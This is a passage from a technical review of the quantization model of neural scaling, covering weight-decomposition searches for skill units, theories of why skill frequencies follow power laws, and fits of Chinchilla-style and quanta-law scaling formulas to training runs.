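Their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), links each component of the weights to one feature of the activations, which controls when the component is active. They argue that weights alone do not determine which of many possible decompositions is right, and that activations supply the missing information. ASPD also learns by reproducing the matrix's own output, whereas VPD learns partly from the whole model's final output, a less direct signal in a deep network.

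They also deleted the components with the strongest effect on a chosen feature and measured how much that feature changed compared with others. In Qwen-3-8B, deleting ASPD's components was 6.7 times as precise as deleting random ones, while deleting VPD's was no better than random. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to VPD, which Bushnaq and colleagues developed to decompose a whole small model.

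The researchers then decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components and looked for a well-understood circuit, the one that predicts "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In this circuit, some attention heads detect that "John" is repeated, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name. ASPD recovered components for several of these steps without any information about the circuit. Deleting one pair of components largely removed the attention pattern that suppresses the repeated name.

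The match was not perfect. One component represented a token that follows any name, whereas the circuit requires the token that follows "John", and several others with similar behaviour remained only partly understood. Tying each component to a feature also has a drawback for anyone looking for quanta, because the researchers choose the number of features. They also set the average number of active components to 32 in their comparison of the three models. ASPD could inherit the problem of feature splitting, and its settings largely determine how many components a prediction uses. As of September 2026, researchers had decomposed complete language models only at the scale of GPT-2 small, though they had decomposed single matrices in models with up to 8 billion parameters.

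### Thirteen units in a network that names numbers

The methods above look for components in a finished model. Minniti and colleagues instead looked for units that form together during training, as their theory of learning order requires. They trained a three-layer transformer to write out numbers in English, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346. The tiny model had about 29,000 parameters and learned from only 300 numbers of one to six digits.

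For each layer and each stretch of training, the researchers estimated how much the overall change in the weights lowered the loss on each predicted word. They put these estimates in a table with a row for each prediction and a column for each stretch of training, then approximated the table as a sum of units. Each unit has a yes-or-no list of the predictions it helps and a curve showing when it forms. One prediction can belong to several units. The researchers added units until the next one would have explained less than 3% of the squared variation in its layer, which gave 13 units.

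Three of the 13 units formed almost completely in the first stretch of training, and the others formed at different times between about steps 250 and 1,500. Together, the 13 units explained 45 to 53% of the variation, depending on the layer. Thirteen patterns without the yes-or-no restriction explained 75 to 79%. Part of the difference arises because about a fifth of the total effect came from updates that raised the loss on a prediction, and the 13 units cannot represent such increases.

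Minniti and colleagues built a second model out of the units, with 36% as many parameters as the transformer, to check whether the units described the transformer's behaviour. On 300 numbers outside the training set, the second model chose the same next word as the transformer 84.7% of the time when both received the correct preceding words. It fell further behind on complete numbers, where one wrong word makes the answer wrong, getting 45.7% exactly right compared with the transformer's 70.3%.

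The researchers also tried to describe what each unit does, using one or two simple properties such as "the previous word was *hundred*". They tested each description on new examples with the F1 score, which combines the share of the unit's activity that the description predicts with the share of the description's predictions that are correct. A perfect description scores 1, but only six of the 13 units reached 0.7. The smaller parts that produce the units' outputs did better, with 23 of 39 above 0.7. Some of the best descriptions look like two skills joined together. For example, one unit's description, that the next word is a basic number word or the number has five digits, scored only 0.62.

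None of the 39 parts came close to matching the skill of skipping zeros, as in writing 3002 as "three thousand two", though one might expect a reusable unit for this. The best F1 score was 0.25. The transformer also made its largest errors on such numbers, so it may never have learned the skill properly. But the researchers caution that it could handle zeros through many small contributions that their method does not detect.

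In a related experiment, the researchers wrote a program for naming numbers, divided it into 20 quanta by hand, and trained a model with that structure. They then trained an ordinary transformer to imitate this model's internal steps as well as give the right answers. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 94.7% on whole numbers, and from 61.7% to 89.0% on numbers with zeros in the middle. This shows that the structure is useful for teaching a network, but not that a network trained in the usual way has the same structure. The researchers had not yet tried training on shuffled targets as a control.

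The 13 units come from one training run, and Minniti and colleagues say that applying the method to less structured tasks will require checking whether the same units appear in other runs. The count also depends on the 3% threshold, since a 1% threshold yields 22 units from the same run. Number naming follows a short, known procedure, and the method has not yet been tested on ordinary text.

### The missing definition

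In his 2026 essay, Michaud argues that without a formal definition of a quantum, no clean experiment can refute his own hypothesis. This objection applies to all of these searches. The 2023 paper calls a quantum indivisible but gives no test for indivisibility.

If a method finds no clear modules in a language model, a supporter of the theory can answer that the method is too crude. The sparse parity check makes this answer reasonable, because QDG got the frequencies wrong in a task with real, separate skills. If a method finds 10,000 components with one setting and 20,000 with another, a supporter can choose the setting that fits the theory best. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty in a footnote, remarking that one would first have to accept that a real network has true mechanisms at all.

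Minniti and colleagues define a quantum more precisely, as a function that the model acquires in one coordinated change and that each input either requires or does not. This would exclude a skill that develops gradually. But they place no limit on what the function may compute, and their method leaves any variation the units cannot explain as a remainder. In the number-naming model, the remainder was about half of the variation, and the definition doesn't specify how large it can be before the description has failed.

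Researchers could make the hypothesis easier to test by fixing a method, its settings and a standard of success in advance. For example, they could decompose two copies of a model trained from different seeds and count the units that appear in both. Under QH1, the same list of quanta applies to every network, so a low count would be evidence against QH1, but only for quanta as that method defines them.

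## Why would the use frequencies of skills follow a power law?

In the quantization model, Michaud and colleagues assume that the use frequencies of skills follow a power law, and from this they derive a power law in the loss. A critic can fairly call this circular, because it explains a measurable power law by assuming another that researchers can't yet measure reliably.

The derivation links the exponent of the use frequencies to those of the loss, so measuring any one of them determines the others. The model also proposes a mechanism, with testable consequences for single tokens and for the insides of networks. But it gives no reason to expect use frequencies to follow a power law, in text or in the many other kinds of data that have scaling laws.

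### From word counts to loss

The best-known power law in language is Zipf's law for words. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, derives neural scaling from it in three steps, each with its own assumptions. He writes Zipf's law as

p_k ∝ k^(−1/β), with β between 0 and 1

so 1/β corresponds to α + 1 in the quantization model.

The first step leads to Heaps' law, under which the number of different words in a text of t words grows as t^β. If β is 0.8, a text ten times as long has about 6.3 times as many different words. The rate at which new words appear falls as t^(−(1−β)). Heaps' law follows from Zipf's law if every word is drawn independently. In real text, a word that has just appeared is likely to appear again soon, so Dębowski has to assume a limit on how strongly words cluster. The more clustering he allows, the weaker his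 guarantee that new words keep appearing.

The next law in the chain is Hilberg's hypothesis, which the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg proposed in 1990. It concerns the entropy of a text of t words, which grows roughly as

ht + A t^β

where h is the unpredictability per word that remains however much one has read, and A is a constant. The extra term is the cost of learning things that the text later reuses. To derive this from Heaps' law, Dębowski models text as a Santa Fe process, in which every statement picks an item from an endless list and reports a fixed fact about it. The fact is a surprise the first time and predictable ever after. He assumes that the facts have no influence on which items come up, and that each fact adds at least a minimum of information to the ones before it.

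The final step, from Hilberg's hypothesis to neural scaling, holds for a much wider range of processes. A model trained on t words can't have learned facts that don't appear in them, so its reducible loss is at least proportional to t^(−(1−β)). A model that can store only n bits can hold about as many facts as appear in n^(1/β) words, so its reducible loss is at least proportional to n^(−(1−β)/β). Replacing β with 1/(α+1) turns these exponents into −α/(α+1) and −α, the same as in the quantization model.

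This is no coincidence, because Hutter analysed a Santa Fe process and so did Michaud and colleagues, as Dębowski points out. The exponents are exact in the simplest Santa Fe process, where items come up independently. In general they are upper limits, because the theorem proves only that loss cannot fall faster. Estimates of β from compression programs are about 0.8 for several languages, which puts the limits at 0.20 for data and 0.25 for parameters. Kaplan and colleagues measured exponents of 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters, less than half these limits.

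The proof uses discrete units only to get from Heaps' law to Hilberg's hypothesis, and they are units of the text, not of the network. A network that learned each fact gradually would face the same limits. Dębowski also expects a weaker assumption to be enough, and notes that the "facts" might just be the arbitrary spellings of words. His argument could therefore be correct even if networks have no quanta.

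Explaining the power law in skill frequencies by Zipf's law also remains largely circular, because Zipf's law is itself a power law, and linguists still disagree about why it holds. We also can't tell from word frequencies how often a model needs a skill such as addition, which applies to many different words.

### Clusters of randomly connected data

In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) starts from data with no power law built in. He represents every possible input as a point on a many-dimensional grid, and joins two neighbouring points if the same function gives the right answer for both. A general-purpose learner receives its inputs in a format unrelated to the task's structure, so he treats the links as random, with each pair of neighbours joined with probability p.

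Percolation theory describes how the clusters depend on p. If p is small, there are many separate clusters. If p is above a critical value, one cluster spans the whole grid. At the critical value, the clusters have no typical size, and in six or more dimensions the number of clusters with s points is proportional to s^(−5/2). Just below the critical value, the same power law holds up to a maximum size, beyond which clusters become exponentially rare.

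Brill treats each cluster as a quantum, since all its points need the same function, and treats the cluster's size as the quantum's use frequency. At or below the critical value, this gives a version of the quantization model. Above it, the spanning cluster contains most of the data, and a network has to approximate a single function ever more finely. The exponent then depends on the dimension of the data, as in Sharma and Kaplan's theory.

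Dimension can also matter at the critical value, because Brill's networks learn each cluster's function gradually. If a network uses n_k units of capacity on cluster k, its error there falls as n_k^(−c/D), where D is the dimension of the cluster, here 4, and c depends on the type of network. The best strategy is to start with the largest cluster and move on to the next when that would reduce the loss more. If the functions are easy to fit, the number of clusters reached determines the loss, and the exponent is α. If they are hard to fit, the fit to the largest clusters matters most, and the exponent is c/D. Brill therefore keeps the discrete skills in the data but allows a network to learn a skill partially.

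He calculates that α = 1, which implies exponents of up to 1 for model size and 0.5 for data. He regards these as limits for an ideal learner. For DeepMind's Chinchilla models, he cites measured data exponents of 0.28 and, in a later reanalysis, 0.37. Both are below his limit of 0.5 for data but above the 0.20 that follows from Dębowski's theorem with β = 0.8. Estimates of β made with a compression program can be too high because the program itself learns slowly. The true β could therefore be lower, which would raise Dębowski's limit.

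Brill's value for α depends on a doubtful step. He ranks the clusters using the chance that a randomly chosen point lies in a cluster of size s or larger, which falls as s^(−1/2). This makes the size of the k-th largest cluster proportional to k^(−2). But this method counts a large cluster once for each of its points. If each cluster is counted only once, the number of clusters of size s or larger falls as s^(−3/2), so the size of the k-th largest is proportional to k^(−2/3). (This second calculation is not in Brill's paper.) The quantization model needs frequencies that fall faster than 1/k. With k^(−2/3), most of the data would lie in tiny clusters, and learning the largest ones would hardly lower the loss.

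His experiments can't settle this. He simulated clusters at the critical value and fitted them with a form of nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts the value at a point from the closest training example. The loss matched his predictions across 50 random datasets. But he grew each cluster from a randomly chosen starting point, which favours large clusters, as his calculation does. He also gave the model the cluster each point belonged to, so it didn't have to discover the skills.

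Even a corrected version would have to explain why p should be close to the critical value in real data. Brill suggests that people choose such data. If p is far below the critical value, the data are almost random and there is little to generalise. If p is far above it, the answer depends on too many dimensions at once to be learned efficiently. This argument is plausible, but it concerns which datasets people find useful, and Brill leaves the search for such clusters in real data to future work.

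### Board positions and the branching of games

In board games, researchers can see where a power law comes from. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained networks of many sizes to play Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and Checkers using AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself. They then counted how often each board position occurred. In all four games, frequency fell roughly as a power of rank, with exponents between 0.75 and 1.05.

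The power law comes from the branching of the game. Suppose players choose at random among b moves on every turn, and no two sequences of moves lead to the same position. After m moves there are b^m possible positions, and each occurs in a fraction b^(−m) of games. Each of these positions has a rank of about b^m, so frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rank. In this simple game the frequencies form a series of steps, because all positions at the same depth are equally common. The rules of a real game smooth out the steps, even when the moves are random.

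This answers the circularity objection better than the other two attempts because the power law comes from branching alone. Skills might follow the same pattern if, as in the revised hypothesis, each general skill branches into several more specialised ones.

The exponents don't fit the quantization model, though. It predicts a parameter exponent equal to the Zipf exponent minus 1, which is between −0.25 and 0.05 here, so larger networks should gain very little. But in Connect Four and Pentago, playing strength clearly rose as a power of network size. This mismatch doesn't cleanly refute the model, because playing strength is a different measure from loss and a board position is only a proxy for a skill.

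Neumann and Gros also changed the frequencies to see whether the scaling exponent would change too. AlphaZero has a temperature setting that controls how often it departs from its preferred move. Lowering the temperature in Connect Four made the tail of the frequency curve steeper and also changed the exponent relating playing strength to network size. They compared only temperatures at which the agents were equally likely to choose a good move, so worse play does not explain the change. The quantization model predicts a linear relation between the two, but the measured relation was not linear. The networks were also already trained, so the experiment changed the positions they faced but not what they had learned. At the lowest temperatures, a few popular lines of play supplied 75 to 90% of the positions, so the slope of the tail describes the whole distribution poorly.

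The losses on single positions are better evidence for learning in order of frequency. Networks had lower losses on common positions than on rare ones, even though common positions come early in the game and take a conventional search program far longer to solve. But the loss rose smoothly as positions became rarer, with no sharp boundary between learned and unlearned positions. Neumann and Gros think this is because board positions are not independent quanta.

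In Oware and Checkers, playing strength improved with network size up to a point and then got worse, a pattern known as inverse scaling. In both games, players remove pieces from the board, so many different matches end in the same few positions. With two kings left in Checkers, for example, only 992 arrangements are possible. Some endgame positions are therefore among the most frequent, but they matter little for winning because a simple search can usually find the right move.

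Larger Oware networks had lower losses on these endgame positions but higher losses on openings. The largest network improved on openings at first, then lost some of that improvement. Neumann and Gros suggest that the correct evaluation of an opening changes as the players improve, while the correct evaluation of an endgame stays the same. Relearning the openings could then be difficult for a large network that has fitted many endgames.

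The quantization model can explain why larger networks spend capacity on common but unimportant positions, but it does not account for forgetting. The link to endgames is only a correlation across four games. Removing all late positions from the Oware training data did not eliminate the inverse scaling, and Neumann and Gros attribute this to late positions only partly matching the overfitted skills.

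### What happens when the training data change

The theories differ on what would happen if someone changed the training data so that use frequencies fell less steeply with rank. According to the quantization model, the loss exponents should fall, and if all skills were equally common there should be no power law. Dębowski's limits would move in the same direction if the change affected how often new facts appear. In Brill's theory, different datasets near the critical value should share the same exponents, because the exponents don't depend on the details of the data. But he thinks sampling fewer examples from large clusters might make loss fall faster than a power law. For AlphaZero, the distribution should change with the rules of the game, especially with whether its branches converge again.

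Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, predict the opposite. They argue that the exponents come from general features of how language models work, while feature frequencies mainly affect the coefficients, the constants that multiply each power law. For example, they trace an exponent of one third for training time to softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. As the model's predictions become more confident, softmax shrinks the gradients, so learning slows.

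Experiments with artificial grammars support both sides, depending on the task. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* describes sequences built by nested rules, where the frequency of the k-th most common rule at one level falls as k^(−(a+1)). When networks classified whole sequences, the error fell with the amount of data D as D^(−a/(a+1)), as the quantization model predicts. But when transformers predicted the last token of a sequence, the large-scale exponent did not depend on a, and it was the same even when all rules were equally common.

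The power law in next-token prediction had a different source. With more data, the network can detect statistical links between tokens that are further apart, and so learn deeper levels of the grammar. In the main experiment, learning each additional level takes about 64 times as much data and cuts the remaining loss to about a quarter. Since 64^(−1/3) is one quarter, the exponent is one third, and it does not depend on how frequent the rules are.

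*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) applies the same idea to real text. It predicts the data exponent from how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer and how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance. The prediction has no adjustable parameters, and the exponents of trained models were consistent with it. This account still starts from power laws in language, but they concern the distance between tokens rather than the frequency of skills.

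The strongest challenge to QH3 comes from data without a power law. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained two-layer transformers on random walks through a network of 8,192 nodes, each linked to about 13 others. A walk moves from node to node along randomly chosen links, and the transformer predicts the next node. All nodes are about equally common, so a learner like Hutter's, which learns each one after a single example, would have an exponential learning curve. The transformers' loss instead followed a power law in both the number of parameters and the amount of data. When loss was plotted against the amount of data, the squared error of the power-law fit was about 24 times smaller than that of an exponential fit.

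Barkeshli and colleagues then moved towards real language in stages. They trained models on text generated from the frequencies of adjacent token pairs, on text generated by small transformers, and on ordinary web pages:

| Training data | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks, all links equally likely | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Random walks, unequal links but no power law | 0.93 | 0.74 |
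| Text generated from token pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Text generated from token pairs has roughly the same token frequencies as the original text, but its parameter exponent is about twice as large. Token frequencies alone therefore can't determine that exponent. This difference also fits poorly with Liu and Gore's expectation that the data mainly affects the coefficients.

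These results show that the loss can follow a power law even when the data doesn't, but skill frequencies may still matter in real text. On a random walk, a model can keep refining its estimate of each probability, and simple counting would make the reducible loss fall in proportion to 1/D. This refinement doesn't require a ranked list of skills, but its exponent of 1 is far above the exponents for language.

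None of these experiments changed only how often skills are needed in real text. Ruoss and colleagues came close to this in chess, in an experiment that Neumann and Gros describe. A transformer trained on positions sampled uniformly solved more puzzles than one trained on positions at their natural, Zipf-like frequencies, but the experiment compared accuracy, not the loss exponent. For text, researchers could mix in invented facts, as Gu and colleagues did, and train models of many sizes on several frequency distributions of those facts. If the quantization model is right, the exponent of the loss on the invented facts should change with the slope of their frequency distribution.

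## Do the predicted exponents and the joint law fit measurements?

In the quantization model, the parameter exponent α_N determines the data exponent α_D:

α_D = α_N/(1 + α_N)

The data exponent should be smaller than the parameter exponent, α_N, by α_N²/(1 + α_N). If α_N is 0.35, the difference is 0.09, which a large set of training runs might detect. If α_N is 0.08, the difference is only 0.006, and one can realistically check only which exponent is larger.

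### Exponents measured on language models

Kaplan and colleagues' exponents from 2020 are in the wrong order. The best-known later measurement is that of Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), who fitted a formula with a separate term for each resource to the training runs behind their Chinchilla model:

L = E + A/N^(α_N) + B/D^(α_D)

Here E is the irreducible loss, and A and B are constants. The reported exponents were 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. The quantization model predicts 0.25 for data, which agrees fairly well with the reported value.

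The agreement disappeared when Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected DeepMind's fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They reconstructed the data from DeepMind's published plots and found that the reported formula did not fit the data. The fitting algorithm had stopped too early, and rounding the constants had biased the formula's predictions further. Confidence intervals as narrow as those reported would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The corrected exponents were 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, whereas the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.26 when the parameter exponent is 0.35.

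| Measurement | α_N | Predicted α_D | Measured α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, corrected fit | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, web text, 2026 | about 0.5 | 0.33 | about 0.5 |

With the corrected Chinchilla exponents, halving the parameter term takes about 7.2 times as many parameters. The quantization model predicts that halving the data term takes about 14.5 times as much data, twice the factor for parameters, but the measured exponent gives only 6.5 times as much.

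The corrected fit also agrees with two other methods in the Chinchilla paper for estimating how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between parameters and data, which is another reason to trust it. Under the formula above, the best division keeps the two terms in a fixed ratio, so N^(α_N) grows in proportion to D^(α_D). The quantization model therefore predicts that D grows as N^(1+α). With α = 0.35, a network ten times as large should train on 2.2 times as many tokens per parameter. The usual rule drawn from Chinchilla is instead about 20 tokens per parameter at every size, which requires the two exponents to be about equal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that this rule holds up when the original analysis is varied.

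The evidence from other studies is less clear. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues plotted pairs of exponents from earlier deep learning studies. In most of the pairs from Rosenfeld and colleagues, the data exponent was smaller than the parameter exponent, as predicted. Chinchilla's original pair, before the correction, was also slightly closer to the prediction than to equality. Some of the studies had varied the number of training steps instead of the amount of data, so the plot may have mixed two different exponents.

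"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" reports exponents for Pythia models that are in the predicted order but differ in size from the predictions. The exponent for loss against training steps was between 0.037 and 0.06, compared with a prediction of 0.077. These figures come from the four smallest models, which were probably limited by parameters as well as training time, and that would flatten their loss curves and make the exponents too small.

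The revised theory, in which rarer skills are harder, can accommodate the corrected Chinchilla exponents. If α is 0.59 and the number of parameters per quantum grows as k^0.68, the formulas of Minniti and colleagues give exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. A quantum ten times further down the frequency ranking would then need 4.8 times as many parameters. But two adjustable numbers were fitted to two measurements, so the match is not evidence for the theory until someone measures how many parameters rarer skills need.

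### A repair in which skills are learned one after another

The prediction for training steps depends on a skill's learning time being proportional to 1/p, where p is the skill's frequency. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, including Michaud and Tegmark, 2025) argues that this is true only of plain gradient descent.

In plain gradient descent, each step is proportional to the gradient, so a rare skill, which contributes little to the gradient, is learned slowly. But researchers usually train language models with Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. SignGD, an extreme version of Adam, moves every parameter by the same amount at each step and uses the gradient only to determine the direction.

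Suppose a common skill contributes +9 or −9 to the gradient of each parameter, and a rare skill contributes +1 or −1. The sum always has the same sign as the common skill's contribution, so the rare skill has no systematic influence on the step. Once the network has learned the common skill, that skill's contribution disappears and the rare skill determines every sign. Because the steps are still full size, the network learns the rare skill as fast as it learned the common one.

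Liu and colleagues trained a small network with Adam on two sparse parities, one ten times as frequent as the other. The network began to improve quickly on the rare parity only after it had learned the common one. It took about twice as long to learn the rare parity as the common one, rather than ten times as long.

They built three simplified models of this process. In the geometry model, the network's parameters are a point in space, and each skill is a direction in which the point has to move. With two skills at right angles, the ratio of their learning times grew in proportion to the ratio of their frequencies under plain gradient descent. Under SignGD, the ratio of learning times levelled off at 2, however rare the second skill was. The result under Adam fell between these two.

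The resource model leaves out the directions and treats the parameters as a shared resource for which skills compete. Let u_i be the part of skill i that the network has not yet learned, starting at 1. The product p_i u_i measures how strongly the skill pulls on the parameters, and each skill improves according to its share of the total pull:

du_i/dt = −η p_i u_i / (p_1 u_1 + p_2 u_2 + … + w)

Here η sets the speed of learning, and w stands for resources wasted on noise. If w is zero, adding up this equation over all skills gives a total of −η, whatever the frequencies are. The total amount of skill therefore grows at a constant rate, and the number of learned quanta is proportional to the number of steps:

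n ∝ S

Since the reducible loss is proportional to n^(−α), it falls as S^(−α), and the step exponent α_S equals α.

The domino model is the simplest of the three. If each skill is much rarer than the one before and nothing is wasted, the network learns the skills strictly one at a time, and each takes the same time t₀. This also gives n ∝ S. The result depends on the equal times. If each skill instead took time proportional to 1/p, the exponent would be even smaller than in the original model.

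When each token is seen only once, the number of training steps grows with the amount of data, so one can compare α_S with Chinchilla's data exponent. The repaired model predicts that the parameter and data exponents are equal, and their values, 0.35 and 0.37, are close. Liu and colleagues point this out but do not claim that the domino model fully describes how language models scale.

They also tested the repair on multitask sparse parity by training networks with several Adam settings. With the best settings, the exponents generally fell between the original prediction, α/(α+1), and the domino prediction, α. The settings also affected the parameter exponent. So the training algorithm partly determines the exponents, whereas the original theory attributes them to the data alone.

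The repair may also stop working late in training. As the network learns more skills, the total pull of the remaining ones eventually falls below w. The denominator of the equation is then roughly constant, so each skill again learns at a speed proportional to its frequency, and the exponent returns to α/(α+1). This happens sooner when w is larger, and Liu and colleagues found that w was larger when the learning rate was higher or the gradients were noisier.

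The equal exponents also conflict with the threshold for data. If a network needs at least τ examples of a quantum, the number of quanta it can learn from D samples grows only as D^(1/(α+1)). In a single pass through the data, D is proportional to S, so a network learning at the domino rate would eventually reach quanta for which it had seen too few examples. No training algorithm could make up for the missing examples. Either the equal exponents are temporary, or the threshold assumption is wrong for language models.

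Liu and colleagues also simulated the geometry model with 1,000 skills and too few dimensions to give each skill its own direction. With frequencies proportional to 1/k, which corresponds to α = 0, the parameter exponent was about 0.34, the same as Chinchilla's. They contrast this with the quantization model, which predicts an exponent of zero for such frequencies. But that prediction assumes infinitely many skills. With only 1,000, learning the most frequent skills first gives an average slope of about 0.37 between the 10th skill and the 250th, by a calculation that is not from the paper. The match with Chinchilla could therefore come largely from the limited number of skills in the simulation.

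### When parameters and data are both limited

In the original model, when network size and data are both limited, the tighter limit determines how many quanta the network learns. Let n_N be the number of quanta the network has room for, and n_D the number for which its data contain enough examples. If n_N is a million and n_D is 500,000, doubling the network's size does not increase the number of quanta it learns.

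In practice, larger networks learn more from the same data, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledged in 2023. A network that is short of data can make up for some of the shortage with extra parameters. A smoother rule allows for this by adding the reciprocals of the two limits:

1/n = 1/n_N + 1/n_D

If one limit is much lower than the other, n is close to the lower one. With room for 10 million quanta and data for a million, the network learns about 909,000. If both limits are a million, it learns 500,000.

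Since n_N is proportional to N and n_D to D^(1/(1+α)), the right-hand side has the form A/N + B/D^(1/(1+α)). The reducible loss is proportional to n^(−α), which gives the joint scaling law:

L = E + (A/N + B/D^(1/(1+α)))^α

where the constants A and B have absorbed the constant of proportionality. If either resource is unlimited, its term disappears and the formula reduces to the original model's prediction for the other. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* calls the formula the quanta law and credits it to Michaud's 2026 essay. Only its two limits follow from the quantization model, and adding the reciprocals is a convenient way to connect them.

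Merrill, Li and colleagues derived the same two limits in *Olmo Hybrid*, starting from an architecture's expressivity, the range of computations it can represent. In the joint law, a more expressive architecture has a smaller A, which helps little when data are the main limit. Their argument also assumes discrete quanta with power-law frequencies, so their result does not independently support the prediction.

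The joint law differs from Chinchilla's formula in how the two resources interact. In Chinchilla's sum, adding a given amount of data lowers the loss by the same amount for every size of network. In the quanta law, larger networks benefit more. Let f stand for the sum inside the brackets. Differentiating f^α once by N and once by D gives

∂²L/∂N∂D = α(α − 1) f^(α−2) (∂f/∂N)(∂f/∂D)

Both derivatives of f are negative, so their product is positive. When α is below 1, α − 1 is negative, which makes the whole expression negative, so extra data lower the loss more in a larger network. The expression is zero for Chinchilla's sum.

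### A test on 20 combinations of model size and data

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* tested this difference by training networks of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million different tokens, making 20 combinations. For each combination, it tuned the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the weight decay, which keeps parameters small to discourage memorisation. The best settings used between 16 and 64 passes.

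The benefit of extra data did grow with the size of the network. To describe it more accurately, the researchers added a parameter ρ to the quanta law and called the result SoftQ:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/D^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

This corresponds to combining the two limits by the rule

n^(−ρ) = n_N^(−ρ) + n_D^(−ρ)

ρ controls how sharply the network switches from one limit to the other. If both limits are a million quanta, the network learns 500,000 when ρ is 1, the value that gives the quanta law, and about 933,000 when ρ is 10. As ρ grows without bound, the number approaches a million, and SoftQ becomes the original rule, in which the scarcer resource alone sets the number learned. When ρ is below 1, two moderate shortages together leave the network with fewer quanta than the quanta law predicts.

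In the main test, the researchers fitted each formula to the 15 combinations with 100 to 300 million tokens and predicted the five with 400 million. They included a formula by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) that discounts repeated tokens and surplus parameters. They also fitted all the formulas to a separate set of runs by Kim and colleagues (2026). The errors below are root-mean-square errors in the loss:

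| Formula | Adjustable constants | Fit to all 20 combinations | Prediction for 400 million tokens | Fit to Kim and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta law | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The quanta law had half the prediction error of Chinchilla's formula with one fewer constant, so its lower error was not due to greater flexibility. SoftQ had less than half the quanta law's error. Chinchilla's formula made its largest error on the smallest network, where it predicted a loss 0.06 too low because it overestimated the benefit of the extra data. The fitted Chinchilla formula predicts that going from 100 to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by 0.35 at every network size, while the fitted SoftQ formula predicts a drop of about 0.26 for the smallest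 network and 0.44 for the largest.

The fitted value of ρ was 0.80 on the researchers' own runs and 1.45 on those of Kim and colleagues. The quanta law's value of 1 lies between them, but neither fit specifically supports it.

The other constants vary even more. The fitted α was 0.14 on one set of runs and 0.59 on the other, and the irreducible loss E was 0.31 and 2.44, respectively. When the researchers left out the runs with 400 million tokens, the fitted E dropped to almost zero. If α reflects how often text requires different skills, it should not differ fourfold between two sets of small networks trained on similar web text. The fits probably cannot distinguish a high irreducible loss with a steep curve above it from a low one with a gentle curve. So although the test is good evidence that parameters and data interact, it gives little information about the value of α.

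The conditions were also unusual, because the networks and datasets were tiny by current standards and the networks were trained repeatedly on the same text. Repeated data suit the quantization model's threshold argument, since repetition adds no new examples of rare skills. DeepMind developed Chinchilla's formula for training in which nearly every token is new, and it might fit better there.

### Larger experiments with mostly new data

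Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta (2026) used two larger sets of runs in *Skaling* to test how parameters and data interact. The first, Farseer, is a published set of 404 runs with 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and up to 512 billion training tokens. The researchers trained the second set, SK-Grid, themselves. It has 134 runs with 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters and up to 316 billion tokens.

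They first estimated the mixed derivative, ∂²L/∂N∂D, directly from the Farseer losses, without choosing a scaling formula. It was different from zero across the whole range and mostly negative, as the quanta law requires. They then raised Chinchilla's sum to an adjustable power k:

L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

With k = 1 this is Chinchilla's formula, but the fitted values of k ranged from 0.31 to 0.45. The new formula predicted held-out runs better in almost every comparison. For networks larger than those used in the fit, it reduced the average error from 1.48% to 0.47% of the loss on Farseer and from 0.83% to 0.39% on SK-Grid. For the most distant Farseer runs, which had both larger networks and more data, it reduced the error only from 2.46% to 2.31%. On DeepMind's original Chinchilla measurements, k was much closer to 1 and the two formulas were about equally accurate, so the strength of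 the interaction differs between experiments.

SoftQ is a special case of this formula. Setting a = ρ, b = ρ/(1+α) and k = α/ρ gives SoftQ exactly, and the restriction this places on the three exponents is the quantization model's relation between α_N and α_D. Videau and colleagues left the three free, so their fits can test that relation. With only one scarce resource, the reducible loss falls as N^(−ak) or D^(−bk), so the products ak and bk are the exponents to compare. (The comparison below is not from the paper.)

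| Runs and formula | α_N | Predicted α_D | Fitted α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer, Chinchilla's sum | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Farseer, with free power k | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| SK-Grid, Chinchilla's sum | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| SK-Grid, with free power k | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

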